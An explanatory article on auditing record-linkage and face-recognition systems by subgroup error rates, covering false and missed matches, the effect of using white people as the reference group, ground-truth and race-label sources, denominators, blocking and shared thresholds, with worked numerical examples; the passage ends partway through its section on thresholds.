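# Auditing algorithmic systems by subgroup error rates, and the problem of using white people as the reference group

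## What an audit by error rates measures

Hospitals, statistical offices, border agencies and police forces need to know whether two records, or two photographs, belong to the same person, and software now makes many of these decisions. It can wrongly join two different people, or fail to join two records of one person. An audit by subgroup error rates measures how often each kind of error occurs in each group, most often ethnic groups, and then compares the groups. The baseline is usually the error rate for white people, and the audit measures how far every other group's rate is above or below it.

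Two hospital cases from the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), which at the time investigated safety incidents in English health care, show what the errors look like. Mrs E, the patient in HSIB's *Local integrated investigation pilot 2*, was 93 and had dementia. When she fell in her nursing home, the ambulance call handler recorded the wrong month of birth and got two letters in the middle of her surname wrong. Emergency department staff searched two hospital systems and the national one with those details and found nothing, so they created a new record, although the hospital already had one for her. She fell again the next day, broke her hip, and went into surgery under the new record. The old record was found only because the pathology laboratory could not match her blood sample to any earlier sample.

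The woman in HSIB's *Local integrated investigation pilot 1* had the opposite problem. She was 75, from a South Asian community, and spoke no English. Her granddaughter called an ambulance and gave the first two of her grandmother's three names. The call assessor's search found a stranger with the same two names and date of birth, and the assessor accepted the match despite the different address. The hospital then booked the woman in under the stranger's NHS number. A week into her stay, a doctor replaced her medicines with the stranger's. She declined to take them, for unknown reasons. A pharmacist noticed the mix-up the next day, and the woman was not harmed.

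In both cases, people did the searching and software only returned the candidates. But a fully automatic system makes the same errors for much the same reasons. One person's details change or get garbled, or two people's details coincide. These problems may not be equally common in every group. HSIB noted that people from South Asian communities often use first names and surnames interchangeably, and that some communities record an unknown date of birth as 1 January. The more people share a recorded date of birth, the easier it is to select the wrong person. HSIB's successor, HSSIB, concluded in 2024 that current identification software and procedures may put some patients at a disadvantage, including people of certain cultural backgrounds. An audit tries to measure the size of any such disadvantage.

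### Scoring a pair

Record linkage finds records that belong to the same person when they share no reliable identifying number. It uses names, birth dates, sex and postcodes instead. The simplest systems apply fixed rules, such as joining two hospital admissions if birth date, sex and postcode all agree. Others give each pair of records a score. *Quality assessment in data linkage* (Doidge, Christen and Harron, 2021) traces most of these scoring methods to a framework that Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969.

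For each field, the framework needs the probability that two records agree when they belong to the same person and the probability that they agree when they belong to different people. The weight for agreement is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. The weight for disagreement is calculated the same way from the probabilities of disagreeing. The pair's score is the sum of the weights over all fields, which treats the fields as independent.

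Suppose, for example, that two records of one person agree on surname 95% of the time, and records of two different people agree on it 1% of the time. Agreement is 95 times as likely if the records belong to one person, which adds 6.6 (the base-2 logarithm of 95) to the score. Disagreement is about 20 times as likely if they belong to different people (99% against 5%), which subtracts 4.3. If the system checks only for exact agreement, two wrong letters like those in Mrs E's name change the surname's contribution from +6.6 to −4.3. The birth month lowers her score further. The stranger in the other case gets full points for the names and date of birth.

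Face recognition has the same structure. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study by the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual steps. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers that carry information about identity. The algorithm then compares two lists and produces a similarity score on a scale the vendor chooses. In one-to-one verification, the system compares a new photograph with the one on file, as when a traveller shows a passport at a gate. In one-to-many identification, it compares the new photograph with a gallery and returns the closest candidates.

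Either way, the system's last step is to compare the score with a threshold and declare a match if the score reaches it. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones. More informative data or a better algorithm can reduce both kinds of error at once, but for the pairs that remain uncertain, whoever sets the threshold is trading one error for the other.

The threshold also determines whether differences in scores between groups become errors. According to Grother and colleagues, the vast majority of biometric systems use one fixed threshold for everybody. If genuine pairs from one group tend to score lower, because the photographs are badly lit or the names badly spelt, more of them fall below the threshold and the group has more missed matches. If the algorithm tends to give higher scores to pairs of strangers within a group, more of those pairs pass the threshold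 and the group has more false matches. Because error rates measure outcomes, two groups with quite different scores can have identical error rates, so long as the scores fall on the same side of the threshold.

### Truth against decision

To count errors, an auditor needs to know whether the two records in each pair really belong to one person and what the system decided. The first fact, which auditors call ground truth, must come from outside the system under audit. Each pair falls into one of four cells, depending on the ground truth and the system's decision. The cell names below follow *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* (Harron, Doidge and Goldstein, 2020).

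| | Same person | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| System declares a match | true match (*a*) | false match (*b*) |
| System declares no match | missed match (*c*) | true non-match (*d*) |

A false match occurs when a system links records or images of two different people. Harron and colleagues give the example of two members of a household who share a surname, sex and postcode. A missed match occurs when the system fails to link two records or images of the same person, for instance after a house move or a spelling mistake.

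The missed match rate is the share of true matches that the system fails to make, *c* / (*a* + *c*). The false match rate has *b* as its numerator, but its denominator varies by field, so a false match rate means little without a stated denominator.

*A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* (Harron, Doidge and colleagues, 2017) gives real counts of both errors for a linkage between the hospital records of newborn babies and those of their mothers. The system had to decide whether two records belonged to one birth, which is not quite the same task, but the errors are counted the same way. Separate records from 15 maternity units held the NHS numbers of both mother and baby, which gave the correct match for 72,817 babies. The algorithm linked 71,884 of them to the right mother and 636 to the wrong one, and left 297 unlinked. A baby linked to the wrong mother has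 also missed the right one, so the missed match rate is 933 out of 72,817, or 1.3%. False matches make up 0.9% of all the links the algorithm made.

Those rates are low, but they don't show how the errors were distributed across groups. White babies made up 68.0% of the correct links but only 55.6% of the babies left without one, so babies from other backgrounds, or with no ethnicity on record, were overrepresented among the unlinked. An audit by subgroup reveals this difference by filling in the four cells separately for each group, with the same threshold for all.

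An audit also has to report false matches and missed matches separately. Grother and colleagues complain that academic papers and press coverage often discuss the "accuracy" of face recognition without saying which error they mean, and that most reports on demographic differences deal only with missed matches. They want both error rates reported for every group at the threshold the system uses.

### One pair of errors, several vocabularies

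The names for these errors vary by field. GAO's *Health Information Technology* (2019), a report to the US Congress on matching patients' records, uses "false positive" when a system joins records of different patients and "false negative" when it fails to join records of the same patient. *FlexRL* (2026), a paper on a software package for record linkage, uses the same terms for links. *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* (2025) pairs a false negative rate with a false discovery rate, the share of declared links that are wrong. In face recognition, the names depend on whether the system compares two photographs or searches a gallery.

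| | Record linkage | Face recognition | Classification in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| System joins different people | false match, false link | false match; in a gallery search, false positive identification | false positive |
| Rate of that error | false match rate, false discovery rate, or 1 minus precision | false match rate (FMR); false positive identification rate (FPIR) | false positive rate |
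| System fails to join one person | missed match, missed link | false non-match; in a gallery search, false negative identification | false negative |
| Rate of that error | missed match rate, false negative rate, or 1 minus sensitivity (also called recall) | false non-match rate (FNMR); false negative identification rate (FNIR) | false negative rate |

Each row of the table matches corresponding kinds of error, but the rates are not always directly comparable because they can have different denominators. The 0.9% in the mothers-and-babies study is a share of declared links, while a false match rate in face recognition is a share of comparisons between different people.

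Much of the thinking about fairness and error rates developed around software that makes yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to detain them or refer them for a scan. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows with an example why one error rate is not enough. A score with a single threshold classifies people in two groups, and the outcome it predicts is more common in group A (50%) than in group B (30%). The false positive rate is 26.7% in group A and 9.3% in group B, while the false negative rate is 28.2% in group A and 52.6% in group B. Two auditors could both calculate correctly and still disagree about which group the system treats worse, because one who looked only at false positives would report group A and one who looked only at false negatives would report group B.

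### The gap and what it is a gap from

A group's error rate describes how a system performs on a given set of people at a given threshold. A disparity is the difference, or sometimes the ratio, between that rate and a reference point. The reference point can be another group's error rate, in which case that group is the reference group. It can also be an average over all groups or a fixed target set in advance. A disparity may be unfair, harmless or an accident of sampling, and the calculation alone is not enough to tell which.

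Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-based name embeddings reduce ethnic disparities in record linkage quality*, gave the commonest version a name. They linked voter records from North Carolina and reported "white-centric disparities", by which they mean each ethnic group's error rate minus the rate for Non-Hispanic White voters:

white-centric disparity of a group = error rate of the group − error rate of white people

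White people get a disparity of zero by construction, whatever their own error rate happens to be.

NIST's page of current face recognition results, *FRTE Demographics*, uses another reference point. It divides the false match rates for people from East Africa, East Asia and South Asia by the rate for people from Eastern Europe. The same table also includes measures with no reference group, such as the Gini coefficient, which divides the average difference between groups by the mean rate.

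An invented example shows the effect of the choice of reference group. A system links records for three groups, each with 1,000 true matches to find. It misses 40 matches for white people, 60 for group B and 30 for group C.

| Group | Missed match rate | Gap from white people | Gap from the lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4% | 0 | +1 point |
| B | 6% | +2 points | +3 points |
| C | 3% | −1 point | 0 |

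When white people are the reference group, group B has a disparity, group C has a small advantage, and white people have neither because they are the baseline. When the reference is the lowest error rate, which is group C's, white people have a disparity too, group B's disparity is 50% larger, and group C has no advantage because it is now the baseline. The errors are the same in both comparisons, and the same 130 people's records remain separate in both columns.

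Negative gaps like group C's also occur in real data. In one of the tests by Lam and colleagues, the missed match rate for Asian voters was 10.4 points below the rate for white voters.

Changing the reference group shifts every gap by the same amount, the difference between the two reference rates. Here that difference is 4 − 3 = 1 point, so each figure in the last column is one point higher than the figure beside it. Group B is 3 points above group C in both columns, and the order of the groups does not change. However, each group's distance from zero does change, which can change whether a group counts as worse off than the reference group at all.

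The choice of reference group can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a hospital's contract with its software supplier allows gaps of up to 2.5 points. Group B's gap is 2 points when measured against white people, so the system passes, but 3 points when measured against the group with the lowest rate, so it fails. The software, the threshold and the 60 missed matches in group B are the same in both cases. A reader who sees only the verdict can't tell whether it reflects the system or the choice of reference group, so any such audit should be checked for which of its conclusions depend on that choice.

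## Establishing true matches and group membership

An audit by subgroup requires data on whether each pair of records is a true match and which group each person belongs to. Every source of this information contains mistakes, which can be more common in one group than in another. Changing the reference group does not remove these mistakes, because they alter the measured error rates.

### Sources of ground truth

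The simplest source of true matches is an identifying number that stays with a person for life. The auditor hides the number from the system, lets the system link records by name and date of birth, and then uses the number to check the links. Harron and colleagues did this with the NHS numbers of mothers and babies.

Someone has to assign the NHS number, often after a search by name and date of birth, so it can be wrong. In one of HSIB's two cases, the hospital booked a woman in under a stranger's NHS number. An auditor who trusted NHS numbers would count a link between her admission and the stranger's old records as a true match. The opposite error happens when an office fails to recognise a returning person and issues a second number. If the system also fails to join the two records, the auditor would count that as a true non-match. These mistakes are probably more common for people whose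 names staff find hard to spell or search for. Linkage software also has trouble with such names, so the audit will tend to understate error rates for the people who have them.

Fingerprints do not depend on names. Gross and Mueller-Smith (2021), in *Modernizing Person-Level Entity Resolution with Biometrically Linked Records*, used them to check links among Texas court records and, separately, among Texas prison records. Harris County gives each criminal defendant a number tied to fingerprints, but keeps the name and birth date as staff entered them at each charge, including any mistakes. Its files from 1980 to 2017 contain 1.32 million of these numbers and 1.72 million combinations of name and birth date. The state prison records have the same structure. The best automated fingerprint systems make each kind of error about 0.1% of the time, far less often than record linkage does.

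Error rates from these files may not apply to hospital or census records, though, because the files cover an unusual population. Men make up 80% of the court sample and 88% of the prison sample, so the files contain relatively few surname changes by women at marriage. Some defendants also give false names, which is presumably rarer among hospital patients.

Where no number or fingerprint exists, auditors usually ask people to judge whether the pairs match. At least two reviewers judge each pair independently, and a majority or a further reviewer settles disagreements. Gross and Mueller-Smith tested this method against fingerprints. Three research assistants each judged 5,000 pairs and were told to declare a match only when confident. By majority vote they found 92% of the true matches, and 4% of the matches they declared were wrong. They were too cautious, especially with Hispanic people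 and women, because they gave too much weight to similar names and too little to matching birth dates.

Gross and Mueller-Smith then trained one version of a matching model on the reviewers' answers and another on the fingerprint answers for the same pairs, and scored both against fingerprints. They also trained a version on a million pairs. The missed match rates below follow from their reported results.

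| Model trained on | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 pairs, reviewers' answers | 19% | 19% | 26% |
| The same 5,000 pairs, fingerprint answers | 11% | 14% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 pairs, fingerprint answers | 7% | 9% | 7% |

With fingerprint answers, the gap between Hispanic and white people fell from 7 points to 1. The gap between Black and white people grew from 0 to 3 points, even though the system missed fewer Black people than before. False matches also became more common. Among white people, for example, the share of declared matches that were wrong rose from 3% to 6%.

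These are effects on training, but an audit that relies on reviewers has a related problem. If the reviewers reject a true match, the audit leaves it out of the denominator of the missed match rate and counts a system that also rejects it as correct. A system that relies on names as heavily as the reviewers do will therefore look better than it is, particularly for Hispanic people.

Auditors can also create test data in which the true matches are known. They copy real records, introduce errors into the copies and test whether the system can find the originals. Gross and Mueller-Smith did this with records of 20.3 million US deaths from 2000 to 2009. Their software produced about 4 million altered copies by swapping nicknames for formal names, misspelling names phonetically ("k" for "ck") and imitating typing and scanning errors. The matching model found 93% of the true matches in this file,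 but only 88% when it linked real voter registers from Washington state. The artificial errors did not include surname changes at marriage or swapped first names and surnames, so the test probably overstated the model's accuracy for people whose records vary in those ways. The results of Lam and colleagues' simulation on North Carolina voter records also depend on which errors its designers included.

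The last option is to estimate errors without knowing whether any real pair is a true match. *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* describes a method that adds synthetic records to the larger of two files. The synthetic records resemble the real ones but belong to nobody, so any link to one of them must be false. Suppose the larger file has 10,000 records and the auditor adds 1,000 synthetic ones. The system links 30 of the synthetic records and 4,000 of the real ones. Real records outnumber synthetic ones ten to one, so about 300 of the 4,000 real links, or 7.5%, are probably false.

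In tests on Italian and American survey data, where the true links were known, the estimates were off by about 15% of the true value on average. That is accurate enough to tell a 5% error rate from a 20% one. The method is less useful for comparing groups. It doesn't estimate missed matches, and one of its worse results came from a region with only about 60 records in each file, which suggests it may be less accurate for small ethnic groups. It also assumes that synthetic records are falsely linked as often as real ones. If most false links in a group join relatives at one address, the synthetic records have to reproduce those households. The paper's main application, to Dutch birth records, kept only mothers of the most common ethnicity.

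### When the hardest cases drop out

Most sources of ground truth cover only some of the people in the files. This matters most when the system is also more likely to miss matches for the people left out. In the invented example below, the auditor can check only people with an identifying number on both records. The system misses 4% of true matches among these people and 30% among everyone else, regardless of group.

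| | White | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True matches with the number | 9,800 | 8,000 |
| Missed among these | 392 | 320 |
| True matches without the number | 200 | 2,000 |
| Missed among these | 60 | 600 |
| Missed match rate in the audit | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Actual missed match rate | 4.5% | 9.2% |

The audit reports no disparity, but the actual gap is 4.7 points, all of it from people the auditor couldn't check. Using the average or the lowest rate as the reference would also give a gap of zero.

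Gross and Mueller-Smith faced this problem in practice. Their system starts with blocking, the step in record linkage that discards most pairs without scoring them. Blocking reduced about 2 trillion possible pairs to 17.6 million but lost 4.8% of the true matches. Gross and Mueller-Smith suspect that fingerprint errors and aliases explain many of the lost pairs, and suggest that results without those pairs may better indicate how the model would perform outside criminal justice. Excluding pairs lost to aliases is reasonable, but the same exclusion would remove a woman who changed her surname and whose birth date a clerk mistyped, and an audit should count people like her. An auditor who drops the lost pairs should at least report how many came from each group.

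### Who chose the label

Nothing can confirm a person's group membership the way a fingerprint can confirm their identity. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) calls self-report the gold standard, and US federal guidelines prefer it too. However, many people are never asked or don't answer. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members had reported their race or ethnicity, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024). Because members chose whether to respond, the company did not think it could generalise from those who did to everyone else.

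In many public records, the race or ethnicity label is a staff member's impression. Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, compared such labels with Census Bureau data, most of which came from the people themselves or a family member. Between 2000 and 2019, the two labels differed for 17% of criminal defendants and 10% of prison inmates. Agencies were usually right about white and Black people. Most errors involved people recorded in the Census data as Hispanic, Asian, Pacific Islander, or American Indian or Alaska Native.

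Prisons recorded race more accurately than courts, probably because they are more likely to ask people their race. Courts typically copy the label from the police report, and legal or bureaucratic hurdles make it hard to correct. Agreement between two records is therefore weak evidence that a label is right, since both may repeat one officer's guess.

Some record systems have no category for certain groups. Of the 23 state prison systems that Finlay and colleagues examined, 6 reported no Hispanic category and 5 had none for American Indians and Alaska Natives. People without their own category are recorded under another, which can change who is in the reference group. For example, if Hispanic people make up a fifth of those labelled white, the "white" missed match rate for the model in the table above that learned from the reviewers' answers rises from 19% to 20.4% (0.8 × 19 + 0.2 × 26).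 Black people, whose rate was the same as white people's, now appear to be 1.4 points better off, although the model hasn't changed.

Official definitions can have the same effect. The US federal standard of 1997 counted people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as white, and a 2024 revision gave them a separate category. As agencies adopt the revision, their white reference group will lose many people with Arabic and Persian names, and its error rate may change for that reason alone. Averaging across other broad categories also hides variation within them. If a system misses 2% of matches in one half of the "Asian" group and 10% in the other half, the audit shows 6%, which is not the rate for either half.

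Some pairs contain two records with different labels. In Gross and Mueller-Smith's results, the model trained on a million pairs missed 11% of all true matches, but only 7% among white and Hispanic people and 9% among Black people. An overall rate can't be higher than the rate in every part, so some true matches must lie outside these three groups, and the model must miss them more often. These matches most likely involve people of other races and people with conflicting labels. Conflicting labels may reflect careless data entry, which also produces misspelt names. An auditor who leaves pairs with conflicting labels out of every group makes the model look more accurate for all the groups than it is.

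Records with no label, or with "unknown", need their own row for the same reason. In Harron and colleagues' study, babies with no ethnicity on record were among those overrepresented in the unlinked group. Hospitals can fill in a missing ethnicity from a patient's other records, but only if the system has linked them. When the system misses the match, the second record stays "unknown", and the error isn't counted for the patient's group. The auditor can avoid this by copying labels across the true matches instead of the system's matches.

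### Labels that arrive late

Even a label that eventually appears may come too late for the audit. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, studied this with timestamped records from more than 1,000 primary care practices across all 50 US states. For 5.3 million adults whose race was on record by early 2024, they measured the time between the first date it could have been recorded and the date it was. About 73% of these patients had some delay, and over half had one of at least 60 days. The study left out roughly 11% of patients, who never had a usable entry.

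Gosciak and colleagues reran an assessment of health disparities among 1.78 million patients for the first quarter of 2018. Just after the quarter ended, race was available for only 59% of them. The researchers held the health data fixed and recalculated each group's rates as more race data came in. Across five groups and six health measures, the first estimates were off by 2.15 percentage points on average. Within individual practices, 13% of the estimates were off by more than 10 points.

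The patients with late labels were older and less healthy than patients without a delay, and they had more visits. They were also more often white (81.2%, against 77.5%), so the reference group's rate changed along with the others. For a common diabetes blood test, the early figures understated both the white rate and the Black rate by about 5.3 points, so the gap between them hardly changed. But for electrocardiograms, the early figures understated the white rate by 4.9 points and the rate for American Indians and Alaska Natives by only 1.1, so that gap was off by 3.8 points.

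Late labels can distort missed match rates in the same way as these test and diagnosis rates, because all of them are shares of a group. The effect could be larger in a linkage audit. Patients with more visits have more records to link, so patients with late labels probably account for more than their share of the true matches.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

When labels are missing, US auditors often estimate them with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It gives each person a probability of belonging to each of six racial and ethnic categories. As Badrinarayanan and colleagues explain, it combines two Census tables. One gives the racial make-up of the people with each surname. The other gives the share of each racial group that lives in each postal area. The formula is:

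Pr(race | surname, area) = Pr(race | surname) × Pr(area | race) ÷ the sum of this product over all six categories

Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are white, 30% are Black and 10% are Hispanic. One of them lives in an area that is home to 1 in every 100,000 white Americans, 8 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 2 in every 100,000 Hispanic Americans. Multiplying each group's surname share by its area figure gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which add up to 3.2. Dividing each product by 3.2 gives probabilities of 19% for white, 75% for Black and 6% for Hispanic, so the address changes the person's most likely group from white to Black.

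The formula assumes that, within each group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. Badrinarayanan and colleagues give a counterexample: Asian Americans named Kim are more common in Los Angeles's Koreatown than elsewhere. Researchers have also reported that the method works less well for younger people.

For the patients with late labels, Gosciak and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names. When it compared a Hispanic patient with a non-Hispanic patient, it gave the Hispanic patient the higher probability of being Hispanic 93.6% of the time. The equivalent figure for American Indians and Alaska Natives was 67.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The method made estimates of the groups' average rates more accurate for all six health measures, but it significantly improved estimates of the gaps between groups for only three. A method can therefore predict individuals'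 race fairly well and still give an auditor a wrong estimate of the disparity.

### How label errors change the gap

An auditor can use the probabilities either to assign each person to their most likely group or to count each person fractionally. In a fractional count, someone with a 90% probability of belonging to group B adds 0.9 of a person to group B's figures. A group's weighted missed match rate is then the sum of the probabilities of belonging to that group for the missed true matches, divided by the same sum for all true matches.

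A hypothetical audit has 2,000 true matches, one per person, and estimates group labels from surnames alone. Of the 500 people with a distinctive surname, 450 are in group B and 50 are white. Of the 1,500 with a common surname, 150 are in group B and 1,350 are white. The audit estimates the probability of being in group B as 90% for the distinctive surname and 10% for the common one, which exactly match the actual proportions.

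We can compare two linkage systems. System 1 misses 10% of people with the distinctive surname and 4% of the others, whatever their group, because it handles that surname poorly. System 2 misses 10% of group B and 4% of white people, whatever their surname, perhaps because people in group B move house more often.

| | Group B | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1, true labels | 8.5% | 4.2% | 4.3 points |
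| System 1, most likely group | 10.0% | 4.0% | 6.0 points |
| System 1, weighted | 8.5% | 4.2% | 4.3 points |
| System 2, true labels | 10.0% | 4.0% | 6.0 points |
| System 2, most likely group | 9.4% | 4.6% | 4.8 points |
| System 2, weighted | 8.2% | 4.8% | 3.4 points |

An auditor who assigns each person to the most likely group for their surname would conclude that System 1 has the larger gap, when it has the smaller one. This method in effect compares surnames rather than groups, and System 1's errors depend on surnames. The risk is especially high in linkage audits, because the names used to estimate group membership also cause many of the matching errors.

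Weighting gives the right answer for System 1 but understates the gap for System 2 by almost half. Badrinarayanan and colleagues avoid assigning people to a single group, partly because earlier research found that assignment produces more error. That may be true in general, but assignment does better than weighting for System 2. An auditor who doesn't know why the system makes errors can't tell which method to trust.

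The mislabelling also affects both groups' rates. With assigned labels, the "white" group includes 150 people from group B and lacks 50 white people whose distinctive surname puts them in group B. For System 2, this raises the white rate from 4.0% to 4.6% and lowers group B's rate from 10.0% to 9.4%. The gap between the groups shrinks by 1.2 points, half of which comes from the change in the reference group's rate.

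Wastvedt and colleagues derived a formula for the bias of weighted rates. They had clinical prediction software in mind, but the false negative rate they analyse has the same form as a missed match rate:

bias = [*M*(1 − *W*)*e*₁ − *W*(1 − *M*)*e*₂] ÷ *s*

*M* is the overall missed match rate, *W* is the group's weighted rate, and *s* is the group's actual share of the true matches. *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the average label errors among missed matches and among the matches the system made, respectively. Label error is the estimated probability of group membership minus actual membership (1 for members of the group, 0 for everyone else).

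System 2 misses 116 of the 2,000 true matches. Sixty of the people missed belong to group B, but their group's probabilities add up to only 49.2 across all 116, so *e*₁ is −0.093. Among the 1,884 matches it makes, the probabilities add up to 10.8 more than the actual number of people in group B, so *e*₂ is about +0.006. With *M* = 5.8%, *W* = 8.2% and *s* = 30%, the bias is −1.8 points, which is the difference between 8.2% and the true 10.0%. The label errors cancel out over the whole population, but they still bias the rate because they differ between missed and successful matches.

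An auditor can calculate *M* and *W*, and may get *s* from outside data, but can't calculate *e*₁ and *e*₂ without the true labels. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore recommend a sensitivity analysis, in which the auditor chooses plausible ranges for *e*₁ and *e*₂, calculates the bias across both ranges and reports the range of corrected rates. If the white rate is corrected in the same way and group B's rate stays higher throughout, label errors within those ranges do not change the direction of the gap.

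A linkage audit should use a wide range of values for *e*₁, because the people whose true matches the system misses are likely to include many of those whose labels are least reliable. For example, a woman who changes her surname at marriage may get one estimated race on her old record and another on her new one, and the same change makes the system more likely to miss the match.

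## Counting false and missed matches at a fixed threshold

An auditor who knows the true matches and everyone's group still has to choose the denominator for false matches, which group to count a false match against when it joins people from two groups, whether true matches that the system never scored count as missed, and which threshold to use. Each choice can change which group looks worst off, whatever the reference group.

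### What to divide by

The missed match rate has one natural denominator, the number of true matches. Auditors divide false matches by the number of pairs of different people, the number of matches the system declared, or the number of records. In the invented example below, a system links two files. Each group has as many records in one file as in the other, and every false match joins two people from the same group.

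| | White | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records in each file | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Pairs of different people (about) | 100 million | 1 million | 4 million |
| Declared matches | 8,000 | 800 | 600 |
| False matches | 200 | 10 | 30 |
| False matches per million pairs of different people | 2 | 10 | 7.5 |
| False matches as a share of declared matches | 2.5% | 1.25% | 5% |
| False matches per 100 records in one file | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

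Group B has the highest error rate per pair, group C has the highest per declared match, and white people have the highest per record. If white people are the reference group, groups B and C both do worse per pair and better per record.

White people have a high rate of false matches per record because their group is large. The system compares each white record with 10,000 others from the same group, which gives it ten times as many chances to make a false match as it has with a record from group B. False matches make up a large share of group C's declared matches because few of its members appear in both files, so few correct matches are possible.

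The rate per pair, the usual one in face recognition, measures how well the system tells strangers apart. The rate per record measures a patient's risk of being mixed up with someone else. The rate per declared match measures the share of links in a researcher's data set that are wrong.

Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues (2023), in *Through the Fairness Lens*, warn that measuring false matches as a share of all non-matching pairs can hide unfairness. If two files list the same 10,000 people, only 10,000 of the 100 million pairs are true matches. Even a damaging number of false matches is then a tiny share of the remaining pairs, so the gap between two groups is tiny too. They recommend comparing groups on the share of declared matches that are correct and the share of true matches found.

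The test used an imitation no-fly list built from US criminal records. Black people made up 52% of the list but only 20% of the passengers. With one neural-network matcher, 19% of the declared matches for Black people were wrong, compared with 5% for white people. The older machine-learning methods that ran on this data made no errors.

However, the share of declared matches that are wrong depends on how many non-matching pairs the auditor includes. In another test, Shahbazi and colleagues matched the names of academics working in China and Germany. One simple matcher found 99% of the true matches in both groups, but 97% of its declared matches were wrong for China and 42% for Germany. The researchers had deleted 80% of the non-matching pairs that involved someone in Germany, to make the Chinese group larger by comparison. If they had kept those pairs, and the pairs had produced false matches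 at the same rate as the rest, the German figure would have been about 78%. The Chinese group would still have been worse off, but by 19 percentage points instead of 55.

### False matches between groups

A missed match concerns one person, so it normally counts toward one group, but a false match involves two people, who may belong to different groups.

*Reducing Biases in Record Matching Through Scores Calibration* (Moslemi and Milani, 2024) and *Evaluating Blocking Biases in Entity Matching* (Moslemi, Balamurugan and Milani, 2024) count a pair as a minority pair if either record belongs to the minority, because a wrong decision about such a pair can harm the minority person. A wrong decision about a mixed pair can also harm the majority person, but this rule never counts it among the majority's errors.

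Shahbazi and colleagues count each pair toward the groups of both records, and also examine each combination of groups separately. An auditor could instead count a false match only toward the group of the person whose record is in one of the two files. That makes sense for a no-fly list, where the passenger is the one who misses the flight. Or the auditor could leave out pairs whose records come from different groups.

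Suppose that two files each contain 800 records of white people and 200 of people in group B. The system makes 64 false matches among the 640,000 white pairs, 16 among the 40,000 pairs within group B, and 8 among the 320,000 mixed pairs. In 4 of those 8, the person from group B is in the first file. The table gives false matches per 10,000 pairs. (For simplicity, the pair counts include the few true matches.)

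| Rule | White | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| A pair with any group B record belongs to group B | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Each pair counts for both records' groups | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Each pair counts for the person in the first file | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| Only pairs within one group count | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The same 88 false matches can make group B look a third better off than white people or four times worse off, depending on which pairs count as group B's. Strangers from different groups rarely have similar names, so mixed pairs produce few errors. Under the either-record rule, mixed pairs make up eight-ninths of group B's pairs and none of white people's. Moslemi and his coauthors chose this rule to protect the minority, but here it hides the high rate of false matches within group B.

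In face recognition, too, the false match rate depends on how the tester pairs strangers. Grother and colleagues ran 195 billion comparisons of photographs of different people from 24 countries. For their main example algorithm, the false match rate in every country was more than ten times as high when they paired people of the same age, sex and country of birth as when they paired people at random. Random pairing understates the practical risk, because someone who uses a stolen passport will choose one from a similar-looking person. NIST now measures false match rates on pairs of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

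The safest course is to publish the counts for every combination of groups, which here means three pairs of numbers. Readers can then apply whichever rule they prefer, although to use the first-file rule they also need to know which person was in which file.

### Matches lost before scoring

Blocking, which discards most pairs of records before scoring them, also discards some true matches. A simple version sorts records into blocks by a key, such as the first letters of the surname, and scores only the pairs within a block. If a woman changes her surname when she marries, her records from before and after may fall into different blocks. The system then misses the match however closely her other details agree, and lowering the threshold will not recover it.

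Moslemi and colleagues measure this loss with pair completeness, the share of true matches that blocking keeps. Their example has ten records, three of them from a minority. These form 45 pairs, 24 of which include a minority record. Blocking keeps 12 of the 45 pairs. It keeps all four true matches in the majority but only one of the three in the minority, so pair completeness is 100% for the majority and 33% for the minority.

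An auditor who looks only at the scored pairs will not see these losses. Suppose a system correctly accepts 95% of the true matches that reach the scoring step, in both groups, and that blocking keeps 99% of the true matches for white people and 90% for group B. Among scored pairs, the missed match rate is 5% for both. The full rate is:

missed match rate = 1 − (share surviving blocking × share of survivors accepted)

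This gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 6.0% for white people and 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5% for group B. To calculate these rates, the auditor needs a list of true matches from a source that did not go through the same blocking step, such as an identifying number. Any true match absent from the system's scored pairs counts as missed. It helps to report these matches separately from those that scored too low, because they were missed for a different reason.

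Blocking also affects the false match rate if the auditor divides by only the scored pairs. In the ten-record example, 21 minority pairs and 17 majority pairs contain records of different people or things, but blocking leaves only 6 of these minority pairs and 1 of these majority pairs to be scored. One false match in each group would give minority and majority rates of 4.8% and 5.9% over all such pairs, but 17% and 100% over the scored ones.

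### One threshold for everyone

For the pairs that remain after blocking, errors depend on the threshold, which is usually the same for everyone. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies that ignore this and compare groups' missed matches at equal false match rates.

Suppose scores are 10 points higher for group B than for white people, both for true matches and for strangers. Suppose also that raising the threshold by 10 points cuts false matches to a tenth and doubles missed matches in each group.

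| Threshold | False matches per 10,000 pairs, white | False matches per 10,000 pairs, group B | Missed match rate, white | Missed match rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 100 | 2% | 1% |
| 80 | 1 | 10 | 4% | 2% |
| 90 | 0.1 | 1 | 8% | 4% |

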